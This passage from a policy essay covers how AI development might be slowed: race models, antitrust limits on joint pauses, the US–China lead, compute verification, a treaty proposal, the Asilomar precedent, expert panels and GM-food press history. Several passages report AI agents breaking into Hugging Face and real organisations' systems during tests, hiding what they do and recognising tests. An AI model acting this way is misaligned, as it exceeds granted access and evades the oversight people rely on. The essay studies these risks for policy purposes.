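If every team knows the others' abilities, the outcome depends on Δ, the gap between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to set its own at s − Δ or lower, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to s = Δ/e before the runner-up would gain by overtaking. With e at 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader takes a tenth of the possible precautions and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

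The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does. Knowledge of abilities also increases it, which surprised the researchers. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's abilities, including its own. But when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a team a large advantage, as in the last row, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' abilities than to know only its own.

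In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores within weeks of each other, so they know roughly where they stand relative to one another. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores makes their relative positions slightly clearer.

The model assumes a finish line, a single winner and no way to make a deal, so it is a poor guide to the size of the real risk. It also doesn't show that inspections are dangerous. The harmful knowledge in the model is about the teams' ability, and an inspector could confirm that a rival had respected a limit on compute without revealing how good its models were. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could let teams escape the race, and warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust those agreements need.

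### What competition law forbids

Anthropic's experience suggests that a leading company can withstand a short delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Investors don't seem to have minded the later delay to pretraining. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

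A longer delay would require rivals to slow down too. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. A rival that wanted to agree would also face a legal problem.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever their justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

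Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if federal officials approved of the pause.

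The legal risk of pausing together depends on how companies arrange the pause. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the companies to pause is the riskiest arrangement, and separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor fall between the two. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

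Several changes could fix this:

- Congress could create a safe harbour for safety work, or copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks, as an earlier article in Lawfare proposed.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into agreements between competitors, could say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Anthropic has asked regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination", according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).
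- Congress could require developers to stop at set thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree on when to release models could use the same meetings to keep prices high or newcomers out. A law that sets the limits itself gives them less opportunity to do this, which is a point in favour of Amodei's November proposals. But an American law would not limit AI development in China.

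### How long is the American lead?

Estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What is compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | How long the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused | About 6 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Leading American developers and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
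| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary, November 2026 | Chips | "Probably many years" |
| President Trump, November 2026 | AI in general | "By a lot" |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the six-month figure, and Freedom Bunker reported Amodei's. Both figures are rough estimates. Amodei's is a chief executive's judgement, and comparisons of published models miss whatever each side hasn't published. The lead can also be much shorter for a particular ability. In June, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that led to the shutdown of Fable 5.

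Bessent's estimate, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, is consistent with the others, because China can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in models. Its developers can buy or rent foreign chips and learn from published research. The chip gap may matter more as AI does more of the research, since a country with more chips can run more automated researchers. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on 16 November, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

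A country can use up its lead only once. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and cuts its pace by half while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 18 months. In that time the Americans make only nine months' worth of progress, so they have delayed their models by nine months, the length of their lead. A larger or smaller cut in pace would give the same total delay by the time China caught up. This calculation underestimates the delay a little if Chinese developers depend on American advances, because the Chinese would slow down too.

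A 60 to 90-day waiting period is expected to cause a delay of a few months, which would fit within this lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for probably would not, unless tighter chip controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too.

### What inspectors could see

The United States and China would not take each other's word for a slowdown. Inspectors could learn a lot from hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them.

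| | What inspectors could observe | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New production, sales and shipments | Chips sold before tracking began, and small groups of chips |
| Data centres | Location, size and power use | What the chips are doing, unless inspectors can go inside |
| Training runs | Whether chips are training a model or serving customers, and for how long | Work that somebody splits between hidden sites |
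| Research | What scientists say in interviews, whistleblowers' reports, and methods in approved training runs | New ideas that need few chips to test |

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, because the technology for checking chips remotely is still immature. Even with that access, reinforcement learning would make inspection harder, because a model in this kind of training spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers.

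These methods are better for verifying a cap on compute than a waiting period, which inspectors could check only with a company's internal logs. An evaluator embedded in the company might see those logs, but a Chinese inspector is unlikely to get the same access. A waiting period may therefore be one of the hardest limits to verify in another country, even though it is the easiest for a government to apply at home.

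### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The treaty they propose would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

1. **Leadership.** The United States and China form an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible.
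2. **Training limits.** The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
3. **Finding chips.** Governments locate existing chips through company reports, intelligence, power records, inspections and whistleblowers, and they track new chips from the factory.
4. **Watching chips.** Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, has to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
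5. **Limiting research.** Members ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty impossible to verify. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars stay legal.
6. **Enforcement.** Members refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. They answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those fail, with other means of disrupting the project.
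7. **Ending the halt.** Members might lift the limits after alignment research has had years of proven success and the world has agreed controls on misuse.

The treaty would cap training compute at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Even DeepSeek-R1, an older Chinese model, used about four times that limit.

The treaty also restricts research because better algorithms could make a small hidden cluster dangerous. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, 16 of them would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster that size isn't much of a threat at first. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of what it was. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks,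 and eventually ordinary home computers could produce one too.

The research ban is also one of the treaty's most worrying features, because governments would have to monitor scientists. According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes monitoring them feasible. They accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence is more likely to create a dictatorship, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the technology.

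Enforcement may be an even bigger problem. Sanctions that might stop a small country are much less likely to stop China or the United States, and disrupting a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Because the treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, a government that openly broke the treaty could start training quickly.

The proposal may already need updating. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that once a model could do a substantial part of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would need more intrusive controls on how people use existing models. Anthropic may already have such a model, given how much AI now speeds up its work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger obstacle is still political, so they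 suggest starting with measures to build trust and share information.

### The US–China dialogue

As a much smaller first step, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed to a regular dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

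The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both). The two statements otherwise match closely, and neither mentions slowing down.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange could be useful later, because a treaty based on capability would need tests that both governments trust. The incident channel could keep one country from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but only after something had gone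 wrong.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, but no written statement from the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). According to the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Trump opposed global rules that could hold the technology back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

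He was more open to an arrangement between the two countries. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. None of the announced results limits the training or release of any model. Another summit was expected at the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

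### Race, slow down or pause?

The Trump administration wants to keep the American lead rather than use it to slow down. Trump said after returning from Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins." Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because their models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. Google's steady releases suggest that at least part of the industry is not eager to slow down either.

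This position makes sense if racing adds little risk. In the game between A and B, if a racer's chance of disaster were 10% instead of 30%, two racers would score 63 each, almost as much as two developers going slowly. An American slowdown could also be worse than none if it let China build superintelligence first. But Bessent supported his case by saying that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and staying ahead of China doesn't prevent that kind of accident.

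Amodei would slow down without giving up the lead. He wants the democracies to set a common pace, keep advanced chips from China, and seek agreement with China on safety where they can. He rejects a pause, partly for fear of authoritarian states. His plan can begin with American law and doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, so it is the easiest kind of slowdown to start. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks on this scale extend beyond the coalition's borders, and proposes a United Nations process for verifying frontier AI. That would give more countries a say, but it would probably take longer than the lead lasts.

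The AI Futures Project thinks safety research needs more time than any American lead could provide. Lifland would use his proposed pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. He cites the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues as one possible deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

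Pausing first is a stronger signal than a speech because the country that pauses gives something up. It would work best if Chinese leaders already thought the race was too dangerous to win and doubted only whether the Americans would stop. If they thought it was worth winning, they could use the pause to catch up. Xi's remarks about human control are mildly encouraging, but he gave up nothing by making them. If talks failed after six months, the United States could have lost most of its lead over Chinese models, leaving little room for the slow development that Lifland wants as a fallback.

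## What can scientists do about timing?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI development, but researchers can act without them. They can hold back their own work, assess the evidence for decision-makers, or warn the public. They can only hold back work they control, and to assess evidence they need the trust of people who disagree with each other. Anyone can issue a warning, but it won't stop anything unless others act on it.

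### The moratorium of 1974

The best-known case of scientists holding back began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in hamster cells, into the bacterium *E. coli*. When she mentioned this on a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer-causing gene. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz told him she wouldn't go ahead. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack also drafted a public warning with a colleague but never sent it.

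This private decision didn't delay the field for long. In 1973, another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put animal DNA into bacteria. Researchers could now fairly easily make recombinant DNA, which is DNA that combines pieces from different sources.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins. The other was joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. *Trust in Science* quotes their fear of new infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines,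 and called for an international meeting.

That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most participants were scientists, but some lawyers and journalists also came. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the two principles they adopted in place of the moratorium: researchers should make containment part of an experiment's design, and they should match the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Most work could then resume under provisional rules, but the participants agreed that some experiments were still too dangerous to do.

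The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice |
| P2 | Limited access and extra precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure than outside, and safety cabinets |
| P4 | Sealed cabinets, airlocks and showers in an isolated area |

The guidelines also graded the bacteria. In one grade, no more than about one cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going outside laboratory conditions. Researchers could partly trade one protection for the other. To clone random pieces of monkey or human DNA, for example, they could use a P4 laboratory with bacteria of that grade, or a P3 laboratory with bacteria that had passed further tests. A few experiments remained forbidden.

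The restrictions gave researchers time to test the early fears. The NIH eased the rules from 1978, as experience and new tests made those fears look exaggerated. In one test, published in 1979, scientists gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse cancer virus and found the DNA far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

### Why it held

Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew each other. Many depended on the NIH or similar public funders, so a scientist who ignored the moratorium risked losing both grants and friends. Nobody yet had a product to sell. The request was also modest, because the full moratorium lasted only about seven months and left plenty of other experiments to do. European biologists had their own advisory committee from 1975, described in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, so American researchers weren't restraining themselves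 alone.

The rules didn't need a treaty to back them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after Asilomar. The convention was binding on states, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it. University scientists who wanted to publish their results would have found it much harder to hide their work.

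Commercial interests soon made restraint harder. In November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford claimed that the patent would help it control safety, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the new rules by using a carrier for the gene that the NIH hadn't yet certified. Because the guidelines bound only institutions with NIH funding, private companies could choose whether to follow them.

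Frontier AI has few developers, as biology did in 1974, but it differs in most other ways. No public agency funds all the developers, and their investors expect a return. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. An individual AI researcher also has less control than Berg had over his laboratory. An engineer can refuse a task, but the company can give it to a colleague or, increasingly, to a model.

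### What Asilomar left out

The meeting dealt mainly with laboratory accidents. Critics have called it technocratic because the participants set aside wider ethical and social questions and invited few of the people the technology might affect. One scientist who took part, quoted by Yi, later complained that it had done "little or nothing" about the effects of commercial biotechnology on universities and society. Ethan Signer, who had taught Mertz at MIT, had already asked "who decides how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied".

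The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in four days. But it left Signer's question largely to patent offices and companies, which had an answer before most of the public knew the question existed. Scientists would likewise be more likely to finish an AI agreement if they limited it to hacking or escaped agents, but others would then have to deal with jobs and concentrated power.

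### Kantrowitz's science court

At Asilomar, researchers judged the risks of their own field. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, thought the people who argue for a position should not also judge it. He also distrusted ordinary advisory committees because their members often had fixed opinions and little public accountability. In 1967 he proposed an institution that journalists later called the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes its history.

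A White House task force under Kantrowitz worked out a procedure in 1976:

1. The court invites interested groups to propose cases and selects an advocate for each side, much as an agency chooses contractors.
2. Each advocate submits statements of scientific fact, and the judges remove any value judgements.
3. The advocates accept or challenge each other's statements and cross-examine each other in public on the disputed ones.
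4. The judges publish the facts that both sides accept, their findings on the disputed facts, and a list of questions that nobody can yet answer.

Kantrowitz suggested using judges from neighbouring scientific fields, who would understand the evidence without having taken sides. Kantrowitz (1977) explained in *Science Court Experiment* that the court would establish facts but make no policy decisions or recommendations. For Astra, the court could have examined whether the model can break into a well-protected browser without help, but not whether closing that gap was worth a month's delay.

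Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. Barry Casper argued that deciding which questions matter is usually a political choice. For example, a court that examined only whether an AI model can design a virus would help a different side of the AI debate than one that examined how many accountants the model will replace. Richard Talbott thought that anyone competent to judge had probably already formed a view. Others objected that cross-examination rewards winning rather than finding the truth, or feared that an official verdict would silence minority views and cut off funding for them.

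The idea still had wide support. More than 250 people attended a public meeting on it in September 1976, 28 scientific organisations endorsed a trial, and both presidential candidates approved of the principle. But after Jimmy Carter won the election, his administration dropped it. Minnesota's governor suggested using a science court in a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the electricity companies and the line's opponents never agreed to take part. Only a few small trials followed, mostly on university campuses. Kantrowitz blamed politicians who were reluctant to create an institution "that might not be easy to control".

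The Minnesota case shows that a court that depends on both sides' consent may never hear a dispute. It doesn't show that the procedure fails, because nobody used it. A version for AI would need the power to make companies hand over evidence, since much of the important information about an unreleased model is on their computers.

### Two scientific panels on AI

Governments have instead chosen committees of experts, the kind of body Kantrowitz distrusted, but on a much larger scale. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) belongs to a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic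 Harm'* (Shein, 2026).

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A writing team led by Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and organisations | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
| Who controls the text | The writers | The panel, without UN review or approval |
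| Output | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Yearly reports, and briefs on urgent matters |
| Policy recommendations | None | None, though it may describe options |

The ban on recommendations has a purpose. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a fragile balance between governments' need for advice that takes account of politics and scientists' need for freedom from political pressure. Countries as different as the United States and China are more likely to accept a shared account of the evidence than an instruction to stop. But the ban also lets a government praise either body's findings and change nothing.

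A yearly report is slow for this subject, but the UN panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, only about two months after the Hugging Face break-in it examined. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a system with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to.

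The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Its page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options.

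In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel's brief misdiagnoses the problem by treating a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglecting ordinary corporate liability. This is partly unfair, because the panel did call overlooked cybersecurity practices the immediate lesson. But it considered the agents' behaviour the more serious concern. That emphasis matters because a fine or a lawsuit might be enough to make OpenAI more careful if it was careless, but even a careful company may need to slow down if current training methods produce agents that hide what they are doing.

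Some political response followed the brief. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They suggested exploring an international institution that could set standards and call states together when models cross capability thresholds. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The UN's next intergovernmental dialogue on AI is due in May 2027.

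None of this has determined when or how fast any AI system is introduced. No government is known to have delayed, restricted or stopped a model because of either body's work.

### Letters and warnings

Scientists who think this is too slow can appeal to the public. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk.

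No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5, so the company may have lost little by waiting, but it didn't commit to doing so. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter did make a pause a subject of ordinary political debate, though its influence is hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

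AI company employees published their own open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Its title refers to slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,100 people signed it, and it may have contributed to the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that August. Employees have influence that most of the 2023 signatories lacked, because the companies would struggle to replace hundreds of them at once. In September, Amodei gave his essay a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

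That month, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, published a paper warning about the industry. Their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. By the end of November, the leaders of both companies had published proposals for limits, but both companies were still developing frontier models and Congress had passed no law.

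Other insiders spoke out individually. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests whether Anthropic's alignment methods work, stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. People who resign can speak more freely, but they lose their direct influence over how the company trains its models.

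In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, made a narrower request. They wanted developers to isolate potentially dangerous models from outside networks during tests, with independent supervision and a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. They also called for an international oversight body, but asked developers to start isolating models immediately (*400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026)).

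Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, replied that the EU AI Act already gives enough protection. That is doubtful for this danger, because the Act mostly doesn't cover testing before a model reaches the market. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who didn't sign, called the incidents engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential threat. Isolating a test system is an engineering precaution, so people who agree with him also have a good reason to support it. This appeal resembles the 1974 letter more than the others do, because it identifies a type of experiment and describes how to do it more safely.

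### Disagreement and interest

Uncertainty among experts does not mean that nothing needs to happen yet, though a politician who hears Hubinger and LeCun may conclude that it does. The earlier timing example shows why. Suppose half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other half at 20%, and nobody can tell which group is right. With the same invented values as before (a loss worth 200 years of benefits, and k = 0.5), the first group would recommend no delay and the second about six years.

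| Chance of catastrophe | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 20% | 6.0 years |
| 10.5% (the average) | 4.7 years |

The best policy uses the average of the two groups' risk estimates, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the risk. The resulting delay is much closer to the worried group's recommendation than to the other group's, and longer than the three years that come from averaging the two recommendations. This result depends on giving both groups equal weight. A decision-maker with good reason to trust one group more should give it more weight, so it matters who the experts are and who pays them.

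People have different interests in how fast AI is introduced. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Meta and of Nvidia, which sells the chips, want to press ahead. An employee with shares in an AI company may lose money by calling for a slowdown, so that warning is more credible than a reassurance from the same person. But people who are independent of the companies can still have conflicts of interest. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close ties between the UN panel and donors who financed the companies it assessed. Such ties don't make the panel's brief wrong, but the panel would be more convincing if it published its members' funding alongside its findings.

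A different problem is that Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, but has also signed or written several of the public warnings. Having both roles isn't evidence of bad faith, and few people know the subject better, but Kantrowitz would have wanted someone else as the judge. LeCun's supporters might reasonably want that too, especially since neither body is allowed to recommend the policies that Bengio recommends elsewhere.

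### Advice before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma. The UN panel gave a similar warning in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

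Evidence about rare failures takes especially long to gather. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. If each case took up one record and all the tests were alike, the rate would be about one in 35,000. A safety trial of 3,000 tests would then have only about an 8% chance of finding any case, and a developer would need more than 100,000 tests for a 95% chance. These figures are only a rough guide because real tests differ a great deal, but they show how a developer could run thousands of tests without seeing a break-in, even if the system will eventually break into someone's computers.

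Scientists who are unsure of the risks can still give useful advice if they say what evidence would change it. The biologists at Asilomar didn't know how dangerous their experiments were, so they set precautions by estimated risk and expected to revise them. AI scientists could do the same when testing hacking agents. They could keep the agents off outside networks and state in advance how many tests without an escape attempt, and what kinds of test, would justify reconnecting them. The isolation would have to be physical, because a record of good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the agents can recognise a test.

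## How do the media and public opinion affect the timing?

Most people hear scientists' warnings through the news, and reporters can affect both what people think of a technology and when it arrives. They can publish what a company or an official kept quiet, which lets others object before a launch. They also choose which risks to write about, so a serious danger may get little attention if it makes a dull story.

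Coverage can also hurt decision-makers politically. A minister who approves a harmful product will see its victims on television, but the patients who died because a good drug arrived two years late are much harder to find, because nobody knows which ones it would have saved. Delay is therefore often safer for a politician, unless a pandemic or a rival country makes delay look like a failure.

### Genetically modified food in Britain

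In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheap, and it sold well. Later that year, GM soya began to arrive from the United States mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained it. This was a bad time to ask for their trust, because in March, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, ministers had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from British beef.

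| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1998 | The supermarket chain Iceland says it will remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food |
| August 1998 | Árpád Pusztai, a researcher in Scotland, says on television that GM potatoes harmed rats in his unpublished experiments |
| February 1999 | Other scientists defend Pusztai, and several national newspapers campaign against "Frankenstein food" |
| March and April 1999 | Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé turn away from GM ingredients |
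| November 1999 | The government and the industry agree that nobody will grow GM crops commercially until farm trials finish |
| June and July 2003 | The government sponsors a national public debate |
| March 2004 | The government approves one GM maize with conditions, and its owner, Bayer, gives up on it |

Retailers probably mattered more than ministers. A supermarket lost little by taking GM soya out of its pies, but could lose customers to a rival that had already done so. Competition, which hurries AI companies towards release, led these firms to withdraw GM ingredients. The government favoured the technology and used the trials to gain time. By the time the trials ended, British farmers had few buyers for a GM food crop.

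The newspapers concentrated on whether the food was safe to eat. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed Pusztai's work in June 1999 and found it too flawed to support his conclusions. The farm trials examined effects on wildlife. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields because of the weedkillers farmers used with the GM crops, while fields of GM maize had more than fields of conventional maize. The press therefore helped delay GM crops over a food safety risk for which the evidence was weak, and the delay produced good evidence about the risk to wildlife.

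The 2003 debate, called "GM Nation?", involved more than 600 local meetings, and nearly 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. But people who spend an evening discussing GM crops usually have strong views already. In a separate survey by researchers at the University of East Anglia, a little over a third of people opposed GM food, and about four in ten neither supported nor opposed it.

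The organisers had expected this problem and also brought together 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They began with milder views but grew more doubtful as they learned more. The government replied that there was no scientific case for a complete ban and approved the maize anyway. Bayer withdrew it within weeks, complaining that the conditions made it uneconomic. The debate informed ministers about public opinion, but the market had already largely decided the outcome.

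### Did the newspapers lead or follow?

European Commission surveys found that support for GM food among Britons with a definite opinion fell from 67% in 1996 to 47% in late 1999. The surveys were too far apart to show what caused the fall, but other evidence suggests it began before the newspaper campaigns. In a June 1998 poll by the firm MORI for GeneWatch, a campaign group, nearly six in ten people opposed GM food, up from about half in late 1996. That autumn, a pollster working for Monsanto, which sold GM seeds, described an "ongoing collapse of public support" in a leaked memo. Iceland had also made its decision almost a year before the campaigns.

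Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002) had the most useful data, because they measured attitudes to GM food before, during and after the peak of media coverage in spring 1999. People thought the food was riskier while the coverage was heavy and less risky once it died down. Their view of the food's benefits stayed low, and their trust in regulators didn't change.

The press seems to have followed a decline in support and then intensified it just as supermarkets were choosing suppliers. The supermarkets' decisions remained in place after some of the alarm had faded. A short burst of coverage can therefore have a lasting effect on timing if someone makes a decision during it that is awkward to reverse.

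### Whose voices, and which risks?

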